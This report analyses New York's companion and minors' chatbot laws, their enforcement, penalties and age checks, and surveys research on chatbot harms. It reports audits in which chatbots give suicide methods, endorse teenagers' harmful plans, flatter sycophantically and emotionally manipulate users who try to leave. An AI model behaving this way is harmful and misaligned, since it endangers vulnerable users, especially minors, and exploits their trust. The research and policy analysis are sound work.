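|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $15,000 | $30,000 |
| 30 days | $450,000 | $900,000 |
| 1 year | $5,475,000 | $10,950,000 |
| 5 November 2025 to 4 December 2026 (395 days) | $5,925,000 | $11,850,000 |

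The wording of section 1703 makes it difficult for the state to count every user who missed a notice as a separate violation. A New York law on social media companies' terms of service allows a penalty of $15,000 "per violation per day", according to the New York State Senate's *Violations and remedies*, but section 1703 does not use that phrase.

If a judge counts only days, the maximum penalty is the same for an app with 500 users in New York as for one with five million. That penalty could bankrupt a small company but would barely affect one of the largest AI companies. Against a large company, the injunction is more useful, as are the claims the office could add under section 349 or section 63(12).

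### Thirteen months without a public case

As of early December 2026, no lawsuit, settlement or investigation under the companion law had become public. The public record consists mostly of letters and statements.

Within a week of the law taking effect, Governor Hochul sent AI companies an open letter reminding them of their duties. WSHU's *Hochul reminds tech companies about new law on AI chatbots* (2025) also quoted James as saying she would not hesitate to hold companies accountable for unsafe AI products.

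On 10 December 2025 James announced that she and 41 other attorneys general had written to 13 companies, including Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, asking for safeguards for children and vulnerable people (MLex's *Major tech companies face push from US states for chatbot safeguards* (2025)). The recipients also included companion chatbot companies such as Character Technologies, Chai AI, Nomi AI and Replika, according to Inside Investigator's *Tong, 41 other AGs turn to AI execs in face of Trump EO*. The attorneys general asked for meetings, and for commitments to change by 16 January 2026. Such a letter can help prepare a legal case, but it does not oblige a company to do anything.

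The office has come closest to using the law publicly in Character.AI's bankruptcy. When James joined the other attorneys general in October 2026 in asking for safeguards in any sale, her office cited New York's rules on suicidal users and reminders, according to *New York AG seeks child safety and privacy safeguards in Character.AI bankruptcy*. The coalition said its members' investigations had found chatbots giving harmful responses to users who discussed self-harm. If that happened to New Yorkers after 5 November 2025, it would raise the question of whether the operator had complied with section 1701. But the filing was not a claim under the companion law, and the Illinois Attorney General, who attributed the investigations to "several states", did not say whether New York took part.

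Character.AI itself had already stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations in 2025, and in 2026 it announced measures to direct users who express thoughts of self-harm to support, Giella reported. The platform will soon have a new owner. The company announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC had won the platform at auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). Once the buyer runs the service, it must comply with the companion law as the operator, whatever the bankruptcy court decides about the extra safeguards.

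In spring 2026, The Business Council opposed the minors' bill, arguing that the companion law had been in effect for less than six months and that the attorney general had not yet had an opportunity to enforce it or issue regulations. The group said a second, much broader law could cause confusion, duplicated work and conflicting obligations. It wanted lawmakers to learn from the first law before writing another.

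This is a reasonable point about timing, although it came from a group whose members would have to comply. It is weaker than it sounds because the companion law produces little evidence to learn from. Operators do not have to publish their protocols, count their referrals or report anything to the state, so lawmakers could have waited another year and still not known how many suicidal users had received a referral. The companion law also does not regulate most chatbot behaviour, so experience with it would not have settled whether to bar particular features for minors. When Hochul signed the minors' law, almost a year after the companion law took effect, there had still been no public case.

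The silence may mean that operators are complying, or that the office is investigating in private, as it often does before it sues. The office may also have had too few people to check. Anyone with a phone can see whether an app shows the notice, so an operator that ignores that duty altogether is taking a large risk.

### California's SB 243

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, less than two months after New York's, according to Mondaq's *California and New York Launch AI Companion Safety Laws*. The table, based on the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis, compares New York's law with SB 243 as the governor signed it in October 2025.

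| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Requires memory and unprompted emotional questions | Requires neither, so slightly broader |
| Notice | To all users, at the start and every three hours | To all users if a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human; to known minors in any case, with a reminder every three hours to take a break |
| Suicide and self-harm | Detect, address and refer | Prevent such content and refer, using evidence-based methods to detect suicidal ideation |
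| Transparency | No duty to publish or report | Publish the protocol and report the number of crisis referrals each year |
| Private lawsuits | None under the law | Damages of at least $1,000, an injunction and legal fees |

The right to sue is the most important difference. An injured Californian can go to court even if no official pursues the case, and can compare what happened with the company's published protocol. If 2,000 people could each prove an injury, the minimum damages would be $2 million, and the prospect of recovering legal fees makes even small claims worth a lawyer's time. The Business Council objected to a similar right in the minors' bill because it expected lawyers to use it to extract settlements.

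New York also considered a companion chatbot bill, introduced by Assemblymember Clyde Vanel in March 2025, that would have let injured people sue and required operators' protocols to cover harm to others as well as self-harm. The budget law left out the right to sue and the coverage of harm to others. A New Yorker whose companion chatbot ignored a suicidal message can still sue for negligence, or for deception if the company misled its users, but not for breach of the companion law itself.

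## What will chatbots be barred from doing with minors?

The 2026 minors' chatbot law (New York State Senate, *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors*, 2026) regulates how a chatbot talks to people under 18, which the 2025 companion law barely touches. It bars operators from offering minors twelve "unsafe AI companion features". A chatbot that tells a 14-year-old it loves her would fall under several of them, yet an operator can allow this while showing every notice the 2025 law requires and running a good suicide protocol. The new law also bars operators from offering those features to anyone in New York whose age they have not checked, so it will affect adults as well. The 2025 law stays in force, and a companion app has to comply with both.

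### Which chatbots and users the law covers

The law applies to any generative AI system with a written or spoken natural language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses to user inputs". This includes the companions defined in the 2025 law. General assistants, whose status under the 2025 law is unclear, also seem to fit the new law's definition, as do homework tutors and talking toys that run on language models.

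Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) cautions that this is only a reading of the text, since no court or regulator has yet applied the law to a general-purpose product. That is right, but it is hard to see how such a product could fall outside the definition, so its maker would have to rely on an exemption. The exemptions cover much the same uses as the exclusions in the 2025 law (customer service, efficiency or technical tools, and internal business use), but they are narrower because a customer-service bot or technical tool must also be "unable to respond on topics outside of the specified purpose". An airline's service bot that will write a limerick on request has probably lost its exemption, and so has a coding assistant that will discuss a breakup. Keeping a bot to one subject is difficult if it runs on a general model, because users like to draw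 it off topic. The exemption for internal use has no such condition, so it can cover an office chatbot that answers a 17-year-old intern's questions on any subject.

If the airline loses an exemption, it can still comply with the law by keeping all twelve features out of its bot or by checking users' ages before offering them.

A clothing brand that puts another company's model behind its own chat window is the operator and has to comply, as under the 2025 law. Brinsa (2026) warned businesses about this in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*. The protection depends on where the user is rather than where they live, so a New Jersey teenager has it while on a school trip to Manhattan.

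### The twelve features

The grouping and the examples below are illustrations. The law itself gives a plain list without examples.

| Group | What the chatbot may not do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Posing as a person or friend | Suggest that it is a human or living character, real or fictional, or has human emotions | "I cried after you logged off" |
| | Claim or imply a personal or professional relationship, or a role as an authority figure | "As your therapist, I think you should stay home" |
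| | Deceive minors about being a machine without feelings | Telling a child that a small part of it is awake |
| | Simulate companionship or deceive minors in any other way that the attorney general lists by regulation | None until the office issues a rule |
| Emotional pull | Give personal opinions or make emotional appeals, even if the user asks | "Please don't go, I get lonely" |
| | Flatter the user or agree sycophantically | "You're the smartest person I've ever talked to" |
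| | Ask emotional questions, or comment on the user's emotions, beyond a direct response | Asking a child who wants help with spelling whether she feels unloved |
| | Put engagement ahead of its own safety guardrails | Holding back a crisis message because users tend to leave after seeing one |
| Memory | Use health or personal matters that the user disclosed more than twelve hours ago or in an earlier session | Bringing up on Tuesday a panic attack that a boy described on Monday |
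| Harmful content | Endorse, promote or facilitate suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, unlawful drug or alcohol use, or abuse of either | Helping a girl hide from her parents that she has stopped eating |
| | Encourage secrecy, self-isolation or avoiding help from professionals and suitable adults | "Let's keep this between us" |
| | Produce, describe or facilitate sexually explicit conduct or child sexual abuse material | Explicit role-play |

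Hardly anyone defends the behaviour in the last group, but people disagree about the other three, whose wording covers a lot of harmless conversation.

The first feature covers fictional and historical characters, whether or not the child believes the act. A history tutor that answers questions in the voice of Abraham Lincoln is suggesting that it is a human individual, even if every pupil knows it is a chatbot. The second feature could cover a maths program that introduces itself as "your tutor", if a court considers tutoring a professional relationship.

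Whether a chatbot complies with the rule on opinions may depend on its phrasing. If a student asks which of two opening paragraphs is better, "I like the second one" sounds like a personal opinion, but the chatbot could give the same advice without one by saying "The second is clearer because it names the subject sooner." Developers can train a model to give the second kind of answer more often, but probably not every time.

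Two of the features, memory and unprompted emotional questions, closely resemble traits that define a companion in the 2025 law. The Future of Privacy Forum noticed the overlap in the emotional questions, according to Brinsa. New York has effectively banned full AI companions for minors. An operator could offer teenagers a chatbot under the same brand name, but it could not remember most of what they confided or ask unprompted how they felt.

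The engagement feature is likely to be the hardest to prove. A transcript can show that a chatbot flattered someone, but the attorney general would need internal documents or test results to show that it kept talking because the company had ranked engagement above safety.

The attorney general can add a feature to the list only if it simulates companionship or an interpersonal relationship, or is deceptive to minors. The office could probably add an animated face that cries when a child closes the app, but it could not use this power against a chatbot that gives gambling tips. Bot Mutiny found no regulation under the law at the end of October 2026. Until one exists, the list covers only the other eleven features.

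### How the age check works

An operator may provide an unsafe feature only if the user is not a "covered minor", which means someone the operator actually knows to be under 18, and the operator has used an approved method to establish that the user is not one. The second condition matters more in practice, because without it a company could avoid the law by never finding out how old its users are. Under this condition, a user of unknown age gets the same protection as a child.

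For a new user in New York, the process should go roughly as follows:

1. The operator starts with the unsafe features switched off.
2. If the user wants them, the operator runs an age check.
3. If the check establishes that the user is an adult, the operator may switch the features on. If the user fails the check or refuses it, they stay off.
4. The operator deletes the information it collected for the check, unless state or federal law requires it to keep some.
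5. If the operator later learns that the user is a minor after all, it must switch the features off again.

Under the "actual knowledge" standard, an operator does not break the law by treating a 16-year-old as an adult if he fooled a sound age check. The law does not settle whether the operator knows his age if he later mentions his tenth-grade homework in a message that software processes but no employee reads. An operator that scans conversations for advertising would have trouble claiming that it missed the reference.

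*New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026) reported that companies must verify users' ages, but an operator that gives everyone the restricted version does not have to. This option may suit the maker of a homework tutor, but the maker of a general assistant is less likely to choose it, since adult customers want the product to remember them from one day to the next.

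Which methods count depends on whether the attorney general's rules are in force. Once they are, operators must use methods permitted under the SAFE for Kids Act and its regulations, along with any further rules the office makes for chatbots. To the extent that such rules are missing, the chatbot law supplies an interim standard:

- the method must reasonably guard against circumvention and keep as little information as is reasonable;
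- the operator can accept a user's own word for being a minor, but not for being an adult;
- the operator must offer more than one method, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user remain anonymous to the operator.

A box marked "I am over 18" therefore fails. Estimating age from a selfie could pass if it is hard enough to fool. An outside service that inspects a driving licence could also pass if it tells the operator only that the user is an adult, without identifying them. The operator would still need a second method.

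Operators must delete the information they collect for age checks, but an operator may need to prove months later that it checked a particular user. It can probably keep a record of the method and the result, since these are not quite the same as the information it collected. Keeping the selfie would be much harder to justify and would add to the privacy risk that age checks already carry.

### Penalties and the undefined violation

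The remedies range from an injunction and damages to the destruction of unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. If an operator kept the selfies from its age checks and used them to train a model that recognises faces, it would break the law, which bars any use of that information except to determine age. The state could then ask a judge to order the company to destroy both the selfies and the model, and losing the model may well hurt the company more than a fine.

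The law also blocks some ways of avoiding payment. A company might put its chatbot in a subsidiary with no money while an affiliate collects the subscriptions. The court must hold both liable if they set up this arrangement to avoid liability unreasonably and it would frustrate recovery. Terms of service that waive or shift liability under the law are void.

The civil penalty is up to $25,000 "per violation", and nothing in the text defines a violation. Suppose an operator lets its chatbot use a barred feature with 200 New York minors, each of whom has 50 sessions:

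| What counts as one violation | Violations | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Offering the feature at all | 1 | $25,000 |
| Each minor | 200 | $5 million |
| Each session | 10,000 | $250 million |
| Each unsafe output, at three per session | 30,000 | $750 million |

The conduct is the same in every row. If the sessions took place over 50 days, the companion law's penalty of $15,000 a day would total $750,000, regardless of how many minors were involved.

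The wording best supports counting by user, because it prohibits providing the features "to a covered user". That would rule out the first row. The attorney general could argue for counting by session, because the definition covers what a chatbot does "at any point" during an interaction. An operator would answer that it made one design decision, which led to all 50 conversations. Either side could win, and in either case a judge can set the amount for each violation well below the maximum. But the possibility of the higher count gives the attorney general a lot of bargaining power in settlement talks, where most of these cases are likely to end.

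Adults can also add to the total, because an operator that checks nobody's age violates the law with every New Yorker to whom it offers the features. If the 200 minors were among 10,000 unchecked users, the maximum would be $250 million even with one violation per person.

The attorney general must maintain a website where the public can send complaints and information about operators. A parent with screenshots could be the first person outside the company to notice a problem. But screenshots are weak evidence of how the company designed the chatbot, because they mostly show only what it wrote.

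### How the attorney general became the only enforcer

At the start of 2026, Governor Hochul proposed disabling certain chatbot features for children, according to Axios' *Spotlight on New York* (2026). The Senate bill dates from 27 January. Lawmakers amended it twice, and its final print lists fourteen sponsors. The Assembly passed it unanimously on 5 June, a few days after the Senate passed it, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026). Gioino (2026) noted in *'As New York’s mom Governor, I’m taking action'* that Hochul, who had made reining in large technology companies a main theme of her campaign, signed the bill the week before the election.

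James's office helped write the bill. Sacha Haworth of The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigned for the bill, credited lawmakers, the attorney general and advocates with drafting it, "not … the industry it regulates". More than 20 organisations and over 300 New York mental health practitioners endorsed it. James's office will now write the regulations under the law and decide whom to sue. This should make enforcement consistent, and the staff will know what the drafters intended. But nobody outside the office will test its interpretations until a case reaches a judge.

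According to Bot Mutiny, the bill originally let injured users sue, including for punitive damages, which are extra damages meant to punish the wrongdoer. The Business Council opposed the right to sue, and the signed version leaves enforcement to the attorney general. Some of the remaining text looks left over from the earlier version. The law defines a "responsible party", including any individual who effectively controls an operator's compliance, but never uses the term. The ban on liability waivers would also have mattered more if users could sue.

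A parent who sues for negligence may be able to cite a breach of the new law. But if the attorney general decides not to act on a violation that injured nobody in particular, no one else can enforce the law.

### January or June 2027?

The law as printed takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the attorney general's announcement of the ASSET unit gave June, according to *New York creates AI enforcement unit to target scams and privacy threats*. The June date is probably not a slip, because Bot Mutiny had seen a news report giving 1 June 2027 within two days of the signing, well before the unit existed. Hochul's press release gave no date, promising the restrictions "in the coming months". The Senate's page for the bill also lists an approval memorandum, in which a governor explains the decision to sign. Hochul used the one for the FAIR Business Practices Act to record an agreed change. The most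 likely explanation is an agreement to delay the start to 1 June, which the legislature has yet to pass. The memorandum would show whether this is right, but its contents have not appeared in the coverage.

The legislature normally returns in early January, so the printed date will probably arrive before any amendment. The attorney general seems unlikely to sue over conduct in February after announcing a June start, and an amendment could settle the matter retroactively. But a company that postpones its work until spring is relying on an amendment that nobody has published.

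### The dispute over the wording

Critics mostly accept the law's aim but object to its vagueness. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told Levy that it is unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins". The forum's examples, which Brinsa relayed, are more persuasive than her general complaint.

In one of them, a child confides in a chatbot and it replies, "I'm proud of you for telling me that." This could be encouragement or flattery. Pride is also a human emotion, and the first feature on the list covers any suggestion that a chatbot has human emotions, so on a literal reading the sentence may be unlawful even if nobody would call it flattery. The chatbot could instead say "Telling someone was a good idea," which is about as kind and makes no claim about its feelings.

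The other example is harder to fix. A child mentions a peanut allergy and comes back the next day to ask about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The allergy is health information from an earlier session, so the law may bar the chatbot from using it to warn the child, and there is no exception for helpful uses. The operator could have the chatbot mention common allergens to everyone who asks about food. It could also let a parent enter the allergy in the account settings, since the restriction covers only information acquired "from the user". Neither solution works for everything a child might disclose. A chatbot tutor that adapts its text layout to a pupil's dyslexia has the same problem, because the pupil would have to explain the dyslexia again at each session.

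The problem is most serious when it involves suicide. If a girl tells a chatbot on Monday that she wants to die, and on Tuesday asks an innocent-sounding question about medicines, a careful adult would answer with Monday's conversation in mind. The new law states that it does not supersede the 2025 companion law, which requires reasonable efforts to address suicidal ideation. The operator of a companion chatbot could argue that this duty permits it to remember the earlier conversation, but the operator of a general assistant outside the 2025 definition could not.

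Hochul claimed at the signing that chatbots could no longer "keep sensitive information about a minor's physical and mental health", LaCasse reported. But the text restricts using the information and has no general ban on storing it. It also doesn't define a session, so if a boy closes the app and reopens it ten minutes later, the chatbot may be barred from using the health information he just shared.

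The Future of Privacy Forum also asked whether a single unexpected output could make an operator liable. Language models vary their answers, so no developer can guarantee that a model will never flatter a child. The phrase "at any point" suggests that one output could be enough, but the law bars "design features" that generate such outputs, and one stray sentence in a million conversations is hardly a design feature. The operator seems to have the stronger argument if the lapse is truly rare. Its argument would be much weaker if its own tests had found the behaviour and it had launched anyway.

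Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include Google and Meta, called the law deeply flawed. It said that companies might have to restrict tutoring tools, homework help and coding assistants, and that the vague language raises First Amendment concerns, according to Brinsa. The complaint about tutoring is partly right. The law doesn't stop a chatbot from explaining long division or finding the bug in a program, but it could restrict what makes a tutor pleasant to use, such as praise and a memory of last week's difficulties. A cautious company might well decide that checking ages is too much trouble and drop all teenage users, who would then lose the maths help too.

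Supporters have said more about the products that prompted the bill than about these examples. The sponsor's memorandum described chatbots that simulate sadness when young users stop using them, to make them feel guilty and keep talking. Jim Steyer, head of Common Sense Media, called the law "the strongest kids' AI safety bill in the country" in Levy's report. Senator Gonzalez accused AI companies of having "profited from rolling out chatbots to underage consumers", according to LaCasse. Matthew and Maria Raine, who are suing OpenAI over the suicide of their 16-year-old son Adam, said after the signing that his death "did not need to happen".

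The point about peanuts still stands, but there is a decent argument for broad wording. A company that profits from children's attachment has a strong incentive to find a design that falls just outside a precise list, and the legislature could not revise the list each time. The attorney general can reduce some of the uncertainty by defining a session or giving examples of acceptable praise. She probably cannot create a medical exception to the memory rule by regulation, because the text leaves little room for one. That would take an amendment, which the legislature could add if it reopens the law to deal with its start date.

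### California's SB 1119

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed a different kind of chatbot law, SB 1119, in September 2026. It requires operators to take "reasonable measures" against harmful behaviour, Brinsa wrote. Developers must assess the risks their chatbots pose to children, show how they tried to remove those risks, and submit to an independent audit, according to Levy. Gluck told LaCasse that the law also bars emotionally manipulative behaviour and requires stronger parental controls. He considered the two states' laws the most comprehensive so far.

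The difference matters most when a careful company has an accident. Suppose an operator runs 10,000 simulated conversations, fixes every fault it finds and launches. A month later the chatbot advises a 15-year-old to keep a secret from her parents. In California the operator could produce its assessment and audit, and would have a good chance of showing that its measures were reasonable. New York's law gives it no such defence, so it would have to argue that the advice did not come from a design feature, or hope that the attorney general prioritised other cases.

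If a company never assessed its chatbot's risks, but no child saw a bad message, it would be in breach in California but not in New York.

California's approach should also produce much better evidence. Its audits will leave a record of what each company tested and what it knew, while New York's attorney general has to build that record through complaints, subpoenas and the office's own testing. But an audit can become a formality, and a company with good lawyers can dispute what "reasonable" means. New York has to prove only that the operator provided a barred feature to a user who was a minor or whose age it had not properly checked, not that anyone was careless.

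## Do the chatbot rules target behaviour that has been shown to cause harm?

Senator Gonzalez developed the 2026 minors' chatbot law with "the most current research on AI companions", according to the New York State Senate. That research provides strong evidence of what chatbots do, because anyone can open an account and test them, but much weaker evidence of how their behaviour affects users. Most of the experiments were on adults. Researchers cannot ethically assign teenagers to a chatbot that encourages self-harm, so there will probably never be trials of the most dangerous behaviour.

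### How many teenagers use chatbots for company?

McClain, Anderson and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17 for the Pew Research Center in autumn 2025. In *How Teens Use and View AI*, they report that 16% had used a chatbot for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice, with a margin of error of about three points. Among adults, 10% told Pew Research Center (2026) that they use chatbots for emotional support, and 4% for companionship.

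A 2025 survey for Common Sense Media, which later worked on the New York bill, gave much higher figures. Of 1,060 teenagers, 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 33% had used one for social purposes such as friendship, role-play or practising conversation, according to *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026). Much of the gap probably comes from different definitions of "companion". *I am here for you* (2025) explains that the survey's broad definition includes ChatGPT when a teenager uses it to talk about their day.

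Pew's 12% is the safer estimate of how many pupils have used chatbots for emotional support. It includes anyone who has tried this once, and it does not show whether doing so helped or harmed them.

In another survey, of 3,466 US adolescents, 14.7% reported that a chatbot had encouraged them to harm themselves, according to the review *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health*. That is alarming if accurate, but it depends on what the teenagers remembered and what they counted as encouragement, so tests of the chatbots themselves are better evidence.

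### How do chatbots answer suicidal messages?

The leading general-purpose chatbots now almost always refer suicidal users to help, as the 2025 companion law requires companion chatbots to do. In September 2026, Nepal, Heo and colleagues ran 2,550 scripted conversations with 17 chatbots from eight companies for *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection*. Each conversation opened with a statement such as "I have thought about killing myself," and in 99.7% of them the chatbot recommended outside help in its first reply.

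The simulated user then refused the help each time the chatbot recommended it, up to ten times. Eight of the 17 chatbots stopped recommending it after the first refusal in at least half of their conversations. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash persisted through an average of 9.94 refusals, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 through 0.01. In all five product lines that the researchers tested in two versions, the newer version stopped sooner.

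Chatbots that stop repeating the referral sooner aren't always worse. The Claude models rarely repeated it but asked about the user's safety in nearly every reply. Gemini 3.7 Flash repeated it constantly, yet once the user changed the subject it asked about safety in only 0.7% of replies. More worryingly, the chatbots that stopped referring sooner were more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support. Suicide-prevention training teaches volunteers to connect the person with other help instead. Only 2% of the replies that urged outside help asked what was stopping the user from seeking it.

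Nobody knows how persistent a chatbot should be. The simulated user had no age or history, and the researchers accessed the models directly, without the instructions and filters that consumer apps may add.

The audit also suggests that the minors' law may bar questions most parents would want a chatbot to ask. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna asked about the user's safety in 90.7% of its replies after the conversation had moved on to medieval history. If the user were 15, those questions would look a lot like the unprompted emotional questions that the law bars.

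Companion apps perform much worse than general assistants. Liao, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users*, had an AI model play six suicidal people, including a teenage boy and a teenage girl. The model held 960 conversations of 20 turns each with public chatbots between May and July 2026. A second AI model counted harmful behaviours, such as giving suicide methods, agreeing with hopeless beliefs or taking the place of professional care.

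| Chatbot | Conversations with five or more instances of harmful behaviour |
|---|---|
| Character.AI, "Therapist" character | 92.5% |
| Character.AI, "Bully Cheerleader" character | 86.7% |
| Character.AI, "Best Friend" character | 85.0% |
| Grok 4.3 | 82.5% |
| Replika | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 16.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 10.0% |

When the teenage characters had suicidal thoughts but no plan, the companion apps averaged 10.6 harmful instances per conversation, compared with 4.2 for the general models. Grok recognised the crisis in 85% of conversations but still scored about as badly as the companion apps.

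The exact percentages are somewhat uncertain. Six experts reviewed the definitions of harm, but a single AI judge applied them. The judge may have been strict, since it found harmful behaviour in 46.7% of conversations even with Claude Sonnet 5. The characters spoke as people in Singapore do, so a New Yorker might get different answers. The makers of all four general models had newer ones on the market by September. Character.AI had also stopped open-ended chats for under-18s in 2025, so its results suggest what a teenager might find after getting around that restriction. Still, these problems can't easily explain the wide gap between the companion apps and the two safest models.

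Teenagers often hint at suicide rather than state it, and chatbots have handled hints less well than explicit statements. *The Ability of AI Therapy Bots to Set Limits With Distressed Adolescents*, a small pilot study from 2025, tested ten therapy and companion bots with simulated teenagers. All ten reacted at once to explicit talk of suicide or violence, but three supported a depressed girl's plan to join her AI friends "in eternity". The two companion bots endorsed 58% of the harmful plans that the simulated teenagers proposed, while the eight therapy bots endorsed 25%.

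The minors' law also covers disordered eating and drug abuse. *Beyond Simulations* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 gave harmful answers to 54% of test prompts on eating disorders, 45% on substance abuse and 29% on suicide or self-harm. For Ash, an app built for mental health support, the figures were 8.4%, 9.9% and 0.4%. OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.2, so its figures are out of date, but the comparison suggests that developers can prevent most of these answers.

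### What can the lawsuits establish?

Lawmakers and advocates told Hoodline (2026) that personal testimony helped get the minors' bill through Albany. Maria Raine, whose son Adam died in 2025, told the television channel NY1 that an AI chatbot was to blame for his death. Bloomberg Government reported that Assemblymember Bores cited Adam's case on the day the Assembly voted.

The allegations in the Raines' complaint against OpenAI are one side's account, and no court has tested them yet. The family's lawyers choose which messages to quote, and OpenAI can dispute both the context and the conclusion. As the case proceeds, the full chat logs can show what ChatGPT wrote, and internal documents can show what the company knew about the risk. Outside researchers rarely get this evidence.

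It is much harder to show that the chatbot caused a death. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and a teenager may turn to a chatbot because they are already in danger. Nobody can observe what would have happened without it. A jury could still hold OpenAI liable, because a civil court asks whether the product was probably a substantial cause, not whether it was the only one. But the verdict would concern one boy and a version of ChatGPT from 2025, and would not show how many other teenagers the product harmed or helped.

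Character.AI and Google settled several lawsuits in January 2026, according to AlgeriaTech, including one over a 14-year-old in Florida who died by suicide after forming an emotional relationship with a chatbot. Companies settle for many reasons, so the settlements don't establish whether chatbots caused the harm.

The cases are most useful as a guide to what researchers should test. In both, a teenager confided in a chatbot over a long period, but even the longer audits stop after about 20 turns.

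### What does flattery do to users?

*Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users too much. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also included three experiments with 2,405 adults. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a quarrel from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic chatbot. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted it more and were keener to use it again.

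The participants were 38 years old on average. The researchers measured what people intended to do, not whether they apologised. The models included GPT-4o, which OpenAI has long since replaced. The study also compared two chatbots with each other and did not include a group that used no chatbot.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include such a group, and its result points the other way. The study gave 1,500 participants a series of decisions drawn from 30 tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger. The chatbot was sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the user's first inclination than against it. Yet people who talked to it moved away from that inclination, probably because it also told them things they had not considered. A more sycophantic version weakened this benefit but left people no more extreme than those who had no chatbot.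 Of 249 experts surveyed beforehand, 82% had predicted the opposite.

The two results are compatible, because a chatbot can inform someone about a share portfolio and also make them more stubborn about a quarrel with a sister. Teenagers' conversations with companion chatbots are more like the conversation about the quarrel.

The longest of these experiments concerns personal advice. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of 1,364 US adults, in which some discussed personal topics with a sycophantic chatbot and others with a neutral one. Afterwards, the sycophantic group were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale) and almost as inclined to take a problem to the chatbot as to friends and family. They did not spend less time with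 other people. These effects are small, but a teenager might use a companion chatbot for much longer than three weeks.

Flattery may matter far more for a few users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined conversations in which users had developed delusions and found that the chatbots attributed grand importance to the user in 37.5% of their messages. But the researchers selected the conversations for those delusions, so the figure cannot show how often flattery leads to delusion, or whether it started the delusions or only reinforced them.

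### Do companion apps pressure users to stay?

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) sent 1,200 goodbyes to six popular companion apps and recorded the replies. PolyBuzz replied with emotional manipulation 59% of the time, Talkie 57%, Replika 31%, Character.AI 26.5% and Chai 13.5%. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, never did. The rate for all six apps was 31%; the study's headline figure of 37% excludes Flourish.

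The pressure also keeps people chatting for longer. In one of the study's experiments, 1,161 adults chatted with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then said goodbye. On average, they stayed for another 16 seconds after a polite farewell, 98 seconds when the chatbot said it wanted to tell them one more thing, and 42 seconds when it said "I exist solely for you" and begged them not to leave. Curiosity helped explain why people stayed for the promise of one more thing. Anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer, and enjoyment explained neither. Three quarters of those who kept typing repeated that they wanted to leave.

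A minute and a half of wasted time is a small harm in itself. The participants were paid adults who had just met the chatbot. A lonely 14-year-old who has used one for months might react more strongly, or might have learned to ignore its appeals. The apps may also have changed since the audit. Even so, users lose almost nothing when the minors' law bars emotional appeals to minors, since nobody needs a chatbot that urges them to stay. Flourish's results show that an app can work without this behaviour.

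### Do reminders that a chatbot is not human help?

There is little direct evidence on the recurring notice that the 2025 law requires. Few users seem to mistake a chatbot for a person. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on persuasion with about 1,500 participants, 98% of those who saw no AI label knew that they had talked to a chatbot. Nearly 30% of them also wrongly remembered seeing a label, which suggests that people pay little attention to such notices.

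Assemblymember Bores justified the reminder by saying that people react emotionally anyway, and he was right about that. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts relevant to teenagers and found that knowing the companion was artificial did not prevent guilt, grief or distress. It is therefore hard to see why a reminder every three hours would. Cheng and colleagues give another reason for doubt, having found in one experiment that sycophantic advice had much the same effect whether people believed it came from an AI or a person.

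Researchers Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo argue that reminding people they are talking to a chatbot could do harm. They warn that a reminder may deepen the distress of someone who is already isolated, according to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they're talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, an account of their February 2026 opinion paper. They also think reminders may encourage users to disclose more intimate secrets, which lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor, WUWM (2026) reported. Their argument is plausible, but it is not a research finding. Laestadius told The Independent that researchers still need to learn when reminders should appear and when they should pause.

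A trial would be fairly easy to run. An operator could show the notice at different intervals to different groups of adults and compare their loneliness and use of the app.

### What could a ban cost teenagers?

AI companions do help some people, at least briefly. In an earlier study by De Freitas and colleagues, people who talked to an AI companion for 15 minutes a day for a week felt less lonely, mostly because they felt heard. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), each conversation brought relief, but the effect did not build up over the week.

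The evidence on longer use is less encouraging. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) describes a study that followed adults in four countries for a year. Lonely people turned to chatbots for company, and this may have made them lonelier. A four-week randomised trial by Fang and colleagues, summarised in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026), found no significant effect of the kind of chatbot use it assigned. Participants who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but loneliness may have caused the heavy use.

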